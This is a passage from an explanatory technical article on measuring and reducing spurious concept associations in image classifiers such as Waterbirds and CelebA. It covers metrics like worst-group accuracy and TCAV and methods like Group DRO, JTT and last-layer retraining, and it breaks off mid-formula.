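# Debiasing Spurious Concept Associations in Image Classifiers

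## What a spurious concept association is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as landbird or waterbird. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures. The network can learn any pattern that correlates with the labels, even one unrelated to what the class means. If nearly all the training photographs of ducks show water, the network may learn to give a higher "duck" score to pictures that contain water. Such a network does well on ordinary duck photographs and badly on a duck in a meadow.

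A *concept* is a visual property that people can name, such as grass, stripes or the ruler a dermatologist lays beside a mole. A *spurious concept association* is a learned link between a concept and a class that holds in the training data but does not define the class. A property that does define the class is a *core feature*, such as a bird's shape when the classes are landbirds and waterbirds. Debiasing means weakening spurious associations by changing the data, the weights or the activations (the vectors of numbers that the network's layers compute for each image).

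The same problem goes by several names, including shortcut learning, confounding and Clever Hans behavior, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) sorts the causes by where they arise. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how the pictures were collected, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. A concept of this second kind, like the signature, is called an *artifact*.

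### Why standard training learns the association

Standard training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the output gets further from the label. Minimizing this average loss is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The formula does not account for how the network arrives at its output, so using the background counts as an improvement if it lowers the average.

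The data set Waterbirds shows how large that improvement can be. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and everything else is a landbird. In the training set they put about 95% of each kind on its usual background. Class and background together make four *groups*, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists the counts:

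| Group | Training images | Share | A rule that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all right |

The background-only rule classifies $(3498 + 1057)/4795 = 95.0\%$ of the training images correctly. It misclassifies all 240 images in the two small groups.

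Average accuracy, the usual measure, is therefore close to useless here. Researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group.

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big]$$

($n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, and the bracket is 1 when the prediction $\hat y_i$ is right and 0 otherwise.) The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero, but it would still score 95% on the average that Sagawa and colleagues report for Waterbirds. Their test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, but they weight the groups by their shares in the training set when they compute the average.

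A real network does better than the background-only rule, but its accuracy in the worst group is still far below its average. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, with standard training. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, it reached 93.8% on average and only 6.7% in the worst group, close to the results of the background-only rule.

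So networks seem to learn the background early. The usual explanation, described in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), is that once the spurious concept fits the large groups, the loss on those images flattens out and leaves little gradient to push the weights toward core features. In Waterbirds, for example, 98.4% of the training images with a land background show landbirds. A network that outputs that frequency can raise its probability for the correct class by at most 1.6 percentage points on each of those 3,498 landbird images. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), networks also rely on a simple spurious feature even where a more informative but more complex one is available. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD has this kind of preference in one small artificial problem.

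A big enough network can memorize the remaining 240 exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that when many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, training tends to end at one that needs little memorization. Using the background and memorizing 240 birds may well require less memorization than learning bird shapes, if the shapes are hard to make out and the network would have to memorize more than 240 awkward cases anyway. In their simulations, the effect depended on how large the majority groups were and how clear the spurious signal was compared with the core one.

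One might hope that careful tuning would get rid of all this. If the tuning aims at average performance, it can do the opposite. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked the matter out for linear regression. Each input has a core part $x$ and a spurious part $b$ (think of a boat and the blue behind it), and the label $g$ depends on $x$ alone. To find out how far a trained model $f$ depends on $b$, they swap in the core part $\tilde x$ of an unrelated image and compute

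$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x, b),\, g\big).$$

If the model ignores the background, $C$ is zero. Without regularization (a penalty on large weights), $C$ is zero on average over the noise in the labels, given enough data. But a penalty often improves predictions on new data, and Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where $C$ is positive and increases with the penalty. The theorem assumes Gaussian data and a linear model, so it doesn't establish the same result for deep networks. The pattern does appear in them, though. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty a thousandfold on CelebA, their second image data set, the average accuracy of standard training rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, while accuracy in the worst group fell from 41.1% to 37.8%.

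The problem persists in newer networks. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trained only a last layer on top of four fixed networks, including the more recent CLIP and DINOv2. With standard training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across its settings on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) got 73.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a CLIP model, which learns from images paired with captions. Accuracy in that group dropped to 18.7% when every bird in the training set stood on its usual background.

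### The CelebA hair-color task

CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled for attributes such as glasses or a smile. Its bias was already in the data, unlike that of Waterbirds, a collage deliberately made to be biased. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious concept is gender. The training set contains 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so women make up 94% of the blond people.

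That 94% is quite different from the 95% in Waterbirds. A rule that labels every woman blond and every man not blond gets only 55% of the CelebA training images right, because most of the women are not blond either. Answering "not blond" every time gets 85%. Being male is still strong evidence of not being blond, since 98% of the men are not. The association therefore reduces accuracy only among blond men, whom the ResNet-50 classified correctly 41.1% of the time, against 94.8% on average.

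### Three kinds of measure

A *concept-level bias measure* quantifies how strongly a given concept is associated with a given class in a data set or model. There are three kinds of such measures.

*Co-occurrence* measures describe the data and need no model. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, defines an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ as spuriously correlated if $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$, meaning that knowing the attribute is present changes the probability of the label. This definition requires someone to have already decided that the attribute isn't what the label means. For two binary variables, the ordinary correlation coefficient can also be used. Based on the counts above, it is 0.87 between bird and background in Waterbirds and 0.31 between hair and gender in CelebA.

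*Sensitivity* measures quantify how much a trained model's output changes when the concept changes and everything else stays fixed. Examples are Bombari and Mondelli's $C$ and the TCAV score, which is described below.

*Accuracy gaps* measure the model's mistakes as the difference in accuracy between the average and the worst group, or between any two groups. This measure is the closest to what people care about, but it needs test images labeled for both the concept and the class. It is also noisy when a group is small. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy is nearly four percentage points even with a fixed model. A good result on one data set also does not necessarily carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group results and found that the best method on Waterbirds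 was the second-worst on NICO++, a similar benchmark.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

To measure a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "stripes" or "water", one first has to find the concept inside the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show the concept (30 were enough in one of their tests) and random images for contrast. They run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, record the activations, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane, pointing toward the concept's side. In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead use the mean activation of image patches that show the concept, which takes less computation.

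Given a CAV $v$ of length 1, the sensitivity of class $k$ for one image is the slope of the class score in that direction:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ is the image's activation and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class $k$. If $S_k(x)$ is positive, a small step toward the concept raises the score. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which this is so:

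$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

with $X_k$ the images of class $k$. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebra means that for 90% of the zebra pictures, a little more stripe in the activation gives a higher zebra score.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV, and a CAV from random images can score high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images for contrast, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. For example, they found with this test that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used network.

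One reason to use named concepts is that it can be hard to tell what a network relies on from heat maps, which mark the pixels an output depends on. Kim and colleagues showed such maps to 50 people and asked them to judge whether a network relied more on the object in the picture or on a caption printed under it. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

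The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the slope, which is a weakness for debiasing. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 2 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's; the second is 3 if there is water in the picture and 0 if there isn't. The waterbird score is $s = a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$, and the classifier outputs "waterbird" when $s$ is above zero. A landbird on water has the activation $(-1, 3)$ and the score $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, so the classifier gets it wrong. The water direction is $(0, 1)$ and the slope along it is 0.5 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. If the weight is 0.001 instead of 0.5, the classifier gets all four groups right and the water hardly affects $s$, but the TCAV score is still 1. Whenever the rest of the network after the chosen layer is linear, the slope is the same for all images, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

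### Where the measures disagree

The toy classifier with the tiny weight has the maximum TCAV score but no accuracy gap. In real training runs, a classifier can rely heavily on a spurious concept and still show no gap if accuracy is measured on the training images instead of new ones. The ResNet-50 that got 60.0% in the worst group of the Waterbirds test set got 100% in every group of the training set, because it had fitted the exceptions one by one.

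An experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that perfect co-occurrence between a concept and a class does not determine how sensitive a network is to the concept. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom of each. In one version of the data the word always matched the class, so a network could have learned to classify the pictures from the word alone. To see what each network had learned, they tested it on pictures without words. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the word, regardless of how often the word had matched the class in training, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the balance varied from one network to another.

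The two main data sets rank differently by co-occurrence and by accuracy gap. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that landbirds make up 98.4% of Waterbirds images with land backgrounds and 14.8% of those with water backgrounds. In CelebA, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. Waterbirds therefore has a much stronger bias by co-occurrence, as it does by the correlation coefficient, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 54 points on CelebA and 37 on Waterbirds.

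This probably has more than one cause. Blond men are a slightly smaller share of the CelebA training set (0.9%) than waterbirds on land are of the Waterbirds training set (1.2%). Blond hair is also rare overall, and groups in real data can differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong. Some of the CelebA gap may therefore have little to do with gender. Accuracy gaps in general call for the same caution. They show where a model fails, but linking the failure to the concept takes a sensitivity measure or an experiment.

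### Projection

A direction for a concept is useful for more than measuring, because one can also subtract it. *Projection* removes from an activation $a$ its component along the concept's direction $v$:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Afterwards $a' \cdot v = 0$, so all images have the same value along that direction. Ahn and colleagues use projection to debias training images. They took the idea from work on fair representations, where researchers had used it to remove gender from words that should be neutral.

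In the toy classifier, projecting along the exact water direction $(0, 1)$ sets the second unit to zero, and the landbird on water goes from $(-1, 3)$ to $(-1, 0)$. Its score falls from 0.5 to −1, which is right. But nobody hands over the exact direction. It comes from example images, and if most of the example images of water also have waterbirds in them, the estimate will tilt toward the bird's shape. Say it comes out as $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. For the landbird on water, $a \cdot v = -0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8$, so

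$$a' = (-1,\, 3) - 1.8 \cdot (0.6,\, 0.8) = (-2.08,\, 1.56),$$

and the score is $-2.08 + 0.78 = -1.3$. Right again. The trouble appears in another group:

| Image | Activation | Score before | After projection along (0, 1) | After projection along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 3) | 0.5 (wrong) | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Waterbird on land | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
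| Waterbird on water | (2, 3) | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.1 (wrong) |

Because the direction was tilted, the projection removed some of the bird's shape along with the water, and the waterbird on water, which needed no correction, is now on the wrong side of the threshold. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.25 repairs this *collateral damage* here and classifies all four images correctly. In general, the repair requires retraining at least the last layer after the projection. The amount of overlap in a real network depends on the concepts, but Kim and colleagues note that related ones, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular.

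### From measure to correction

These pieces form a loop. Someone measures the association, and a *trigger* (a threshold, a fixed rule, or a person's decision) starts a correction. The correction changes the data, the weights or the activations, and then someone measures the association again. In Ahn and colleagues' system, the measure is the between-class disparity, roughly how much more a concept resembles the images of one class than those of the other, and the trigger is a person looking at a chart. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) guides the correction during training with concept sensitivity, a number that tracks how unevenly a concept matters across different parts of the data.

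Correlation alone cannot show which of two features is spurious. The 0.87 correlation between bird and background is symmetric, so if the same pictures were relabeled by habitat, the background would become the core feature and the bird the spurious one, with the same coefficient. Someone has to choose the core feature based on what the classifier is for. Wu and colleagues point out that if every cat in the training set lies on a bed, nothing in that set can show that the cat is the stable feature and the bed is incidental. Telling them apart then requires either a person who knows what a cat is or pictures of cats in other places.

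After projection, the component along $v$ is zero by construction for every image, so debiasing will appear successful on any measure that uses the same $v$. This is true even for the tilted direction in the table, where projection causes the waterbird on water to be misclassified. A second measurement is useful only if it can detect failure, so it must use something other than the removed direction, such as the accuracy of each group on new images.

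## Retraining on Waterbirds with group labels, guessed groups or a new last layer

The accuracy of each group can guide training as well as measure the final result. Sagawa and colleagues assembled the Waterbirds images themselves, so they know the background of every training image. Training can then focus on whichever of the four groups the model currently classifies worst. For ordinary photographs, somebody would have to look at every image and record the background, and much of the later work tries to get the same accuracy with fewer labels.

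### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues call their procedure group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all images, Group DRO minimizes the average loss in the group where that average is highest:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The 56 waterbirds on land can now outweigh the 3,498 landbirds on land if their average loss is higher. The group labels are needed only for training, because at test time the network takes only the image as input.

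One could take the maximum literally and always train on the currently worst group, but Sagawa and colleagues found that updating the weights gradually is more stable. They keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the four weights adding up to 1, and repeat these steps:

1. Draw a group at random, then an image from that group, and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
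3. Divide all four weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this image, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose all the weights are 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The group's weight rises to $0.25 \cdot e^{0.2} = 0.305$. The weights now sum to 1.055, and dividing by that sum gives this group 0.289 and each of the others 0.237. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.01 would have left the weights almost unchanged. Over thousands of steps, groups with high losses gain weight, then lose it as the network improves on them. Updating the weights adds less than 5% to the running time.

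A large network can make all this pointless. If it fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, so the maximum and the average are both close to zero and it hardly matters which one the procedure minimizes. This happened on CelebA, where Group DRO with the usual settings got 41.1% in the worst group, the same as standard training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting everything, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy on the test images was as follows:

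| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When a network cannot fit every image, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty, standard training correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group even in the Waterbirds training set, while Group DRO correctly classified 97.5%.

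Accuracy still fell more between training and test for small groups, by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This adds $0.134\,C$ for waterbirds on land and $0.017\,C$ for landbirds on land, so training keeps reducing the small group's loss after it has dropped to the level of the others. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With a wider search over settings, they reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

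Imperfect groups can still help. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

### Balancing the groups

A simpler use of the same labels is to draw training images from each group equally often. In the wider search, equal sampling got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO scored 3.4 and 5.6 points higher, which is about two standard deviations of the difference on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Its advantage on these data sets is therefore likely but not large. On a text task, equal sampling did worse than standard training, apparently because the network fitted the rare group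 at the expense of the others.

Group DRO also has a theoretical advantage over fixed weights. If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution as Group DRO, but for neural networks there may be no such set. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

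Another method discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves $4 \cdot 56 = 224$ images, less than 5% of the training set. Even so, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA for this method. Balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels, can also help, according to earlier work cited in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022).

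### Guessing the groups from a first network's errors

Early in training, a network depends so heavily on the background that its mistakes show where the background misleads. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use those mistakes in place of group labels. Their method, JTT, trains a first network in the standard way but stops before it has memorized the exceptions. The training images that this network gets wrong form the error set $E$. A second network then trains on data in which each image from $E$ appears $\lambda$ times, which amounts to minimizing

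$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The second network reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. The shares that Liu and colleagues report imply that more than half of it consisted of waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. They attribute this to waterbirds being rare overall (23% of the training images), which leads the first network to make more mistakes on them whatever the background. JTT therefore balances the classes as well as the groups. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.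 When they swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy stayed at 86.0%, so the mix of groups seems to matter, while the choice of images within each group hardly does.

JTT trains without group labels but needs them to choose its settings. The most important settings are $\lambda$ and the point at which the first network stops training, which on Waterbirds had to be after 40 to 60 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which contains images that the network does not train on. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, worse than standard training with well-chosen settings. With only 119 labeled validation images from Waterbirds, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%. Labeling even a small validation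 set requires knowing which spurious concept to look for.

### Guessing the groups from a concept

Someone who suspects a particular concept can also supply pictures of it. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, present a method of this kind from 2024, Concept DRO. For Waterbirds, they had the image generator Stable Diffusion make 50 pictures of land scenes and 50 of water scenes, without birds. They then:

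1. train a network on Waterbirds in the standard way;
2. run the generated pictures through it and compute a CAV that points from water to land;
3. score every training and validation image by the cosine similarity between its activation and the CAV;
4. fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and label each image "land" or "water" according to the curve it more likely belongs to;
5. run Group DRO with these labels.

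The first network's heavy reliance on the background helps here because it makes the network's activations separate land from water well. The guessed labels had a precision of 76% and a recall of 84%. Concept DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, each within about a point of Group DRO with true labels in the same experiments.

The method needs no group labels for tuning either, because Yang and colleagues use the guessed ones. It does require knowing what the concept looks like in the data. Their prompts asked for bamboo, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake, the four kinds of scene in Waterbirds. When they asked only for a "land background" or "water background", worst-group accuracy fell to 53.1%, below the 62.6% of standard training. The corresponding result on CelebA was 75.6%, still far above standard training. A poor concept set is also hard to notice,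 because the validation score depends on the labels guessed from it.

### Keeping the features and refitting the last layer

All these methods retrain the whole network, and Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether that is necessary. They trained ResNet-50 networks in the standard way on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, then tested them on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain gray background.

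| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. When the background was removed from the images, it still classified the birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. So its activations must contain usable information about the bird, and much of the problem must lie in how the network combines this information with the background.

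The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations. In the toy classifier with the score $a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$, lowering the 0.5 to zero would remove the influence of the water without changing anything else.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) looks for such weights automatically. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the standard way, freeze all but the last layer, and replace that layer with one fitted on a small set of images with equally many from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They draw ten random balanced subsets from the validation images, fit the layer on each and average the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both.

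Like JTT, DFR needs group labels for the validation images, but it also trains on those images. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them for training, since nearly every competing method needs them for tuning anyway. The images should be new to the network. Refitting the last layer on images from the original training set worked less well, probably because the network had already fitted them. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, applies the same idea by setting aside part of the training set for the last layer. Nguyen reports consistently better results than Group DRO, which can overfit the small groups.

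A weakness of the gray-background experiment is that its networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and the information about birds may come from there. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, cite an earlier finding that an ImageNet network reaches about 88% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds when only its last layer is replaced. The success of DFR on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from biased data.

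Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining on images with a simple handwritten digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom image determined the class. When the digit always matched the class, the trained networks got 0% in the worst group. Retraining the last layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothes. When it showed photographs of cars and trucks, the hardest of the three, retraining worked only if at least a few training images (1% or 5%) broke the pattern. Networks can thus learn core features through standard training without ImageNet pretraining, although a perfect correlation with a much simpler feature can prevent this.

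### Whether the last layer is enough

A new last layer can only recombine the features that the frozen layers compute. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues indicates how much this can matter. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, and training the entire network on such images raised it to 81.4%. However, the fully trained network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs than the one with the refitted layer (60.3% against 65.1%).

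Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions had a colored patch on the skin next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. To get a balanced set, Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto malignant images, because the real data had no such group. The accuracies were:

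| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group that had been worst gained 21 points, and benign lesions without a patch lost 17. Some of this may have little to do with patches. Malignant lesions went from 12% of the training images to half of the balanced set, which would by itself push the classifier toward answering "malignant", and both malignant groups did improve while both benign groups got worse. The pattern after DFR still suggests that patches matter, but in a new direction, since lesions of both kinds are now easier for the classifier if they have a patch. (Methods of this family also failed on skin lesions in Wu and colleagues' experiments with Discover and Cure.)

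To find out why, Le and colleagues looked at heat maps for single units in the layer below the last. Some units responded only to the lesion. Others responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR turned these off. But some of the units it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. Such a unit carries little information about the lesion when a patch is present, and reweighting the last layer can't recover that information from it, though other units may still supply it. If the unit instead added the two signals, the last layer could subtract the patch signal using a unit that responds only to patches. The evidence also consists of selected heat maps, which Le and colleagues say may not be accurate enough.

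Hameed and colleagues suspect that useful features get lost even earlier, because a network can discard information on the way to its last layers. Their variant of DFR gives the new classifier access to all layers. It first fits a linear classifier on the activations of every layer together, using balanced data and a penalty that favors relying on few features. It then keeps the features with the largest weights and fits the final classifier on those. They compared it with their own runs of DFR:

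| Data set | DFR | All-layer variant |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

This modestly supports their suspicion. The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clear within their experiments, but Kirichenko and colleagues had already reported 88.3% there with the last layer alone. Most of the features the procedure selected also came from the late layers.

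### Training the features to ignore the background

If the features are the problem, one can change the loss that shapes them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, do this with a method called SCER, which needs a group label for every training image. They compute the mean activation of each group. The difference between the means of the same class on two backgrounds gives a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the difference between two classes on the same background gives a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. For a class with last-layer weights $\beta$, they then compute

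$$S = \frac{\beta \cdot \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}}, \qquad K = \frac{\beta \cdot \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The denominator is the standard deviation of the class score, so $S$ is the number of standard deviations by which the score moves when the background changes, and $K$ is the same for a change of class. Both are sensitivity measures in the sense of TCAV, except that they keep the size of the effect. SCER averages them over the classes, adds a multiple of $S$ to the worst-group loss and subtracts a multiple of $K$, so the measure acts as a correction at every training step.

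Park and colleagues prove that in an idealized model the worst-group error is typically $\Phi\big(\tfrac12(S - K)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $K$ is how many standard deviations the score moves when the class changes, and $S$ is how many it moves when the background changes. If $K = 3$ and $S = 1$, the error is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. If the background had no effect, the error would be $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 7%.

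SCER got 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Its Waterbirds result is close to the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for Group DRO. The improvement looks large in the paper's table because Park and colleagues took their Group DRO figure, 78.6%, from an earlier benchmark. Their experiments on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is correlated with the class, give a fairer comparison. With a correlation of 95%, adding SCER's two new terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. In a harder test that left one group out of the training data entirely, SCER got 59.6% and Group DRO got 44.1%.

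### Replacing the balanced labeled set

Other recent methods keep the features frozen but try to avoid the group labels that DFR needs for its balanced set. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) generate that set. They cluster each class's training images by their CLIP features, assuming that images with the same conspicuous background end up together. This is mostly true on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the clusters were 94% and 98% pure, and less so on MetaShift (73%), a set of photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings. They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion to generate images of any given class and cluster. First they generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from rare clusters, and train a network on the real and generated images. Then they generate a small set with equally many images from each cluster (after merging near-duplicates) and refit the last layer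 on it.

Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, without group labels even for tuning. The clusters are only a guess at the groups, and the images in a rare cluster may share a pose or lighting unrelated to the bias. Luo and colleagues expect such images to do little harm, because the method adds images and never removes any.

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) edits activations instead of images. It starts with the activations of a class-balanced sample of training images and collects the validation images in each class on which the current classifier has the highest loss. The method then alternates between two loops. The inner loop fits the last layer to the sample's activations for a few steps, and the outer loop edits those activations so that the resulting layer does better on the high-loss images. The process takes a few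 minutes on a single graphics processor.

This needs no group labels, but the makeup of the validation set can still provide group information. In the standard Waterbirds split, half of the validation images of each kind of bird have the unusual background, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted a stable basis for comparing methods. The images with the highest losses are therefore likely to be ones with the unusual background. A validation set drawn from the same biased source as the training data would contain few such images, and mislabeled images could make up a large share of those with the highest losses.

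### Selecting a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, leave the training method as it is and choose better data for it. Common methods of data selection rank images by difficulty, usually by some form of the loss. In a biased data set this ranking mostly reflects the background. Fazla and Hashemi prove for a simplified model that the spurious feature is learned first if

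$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

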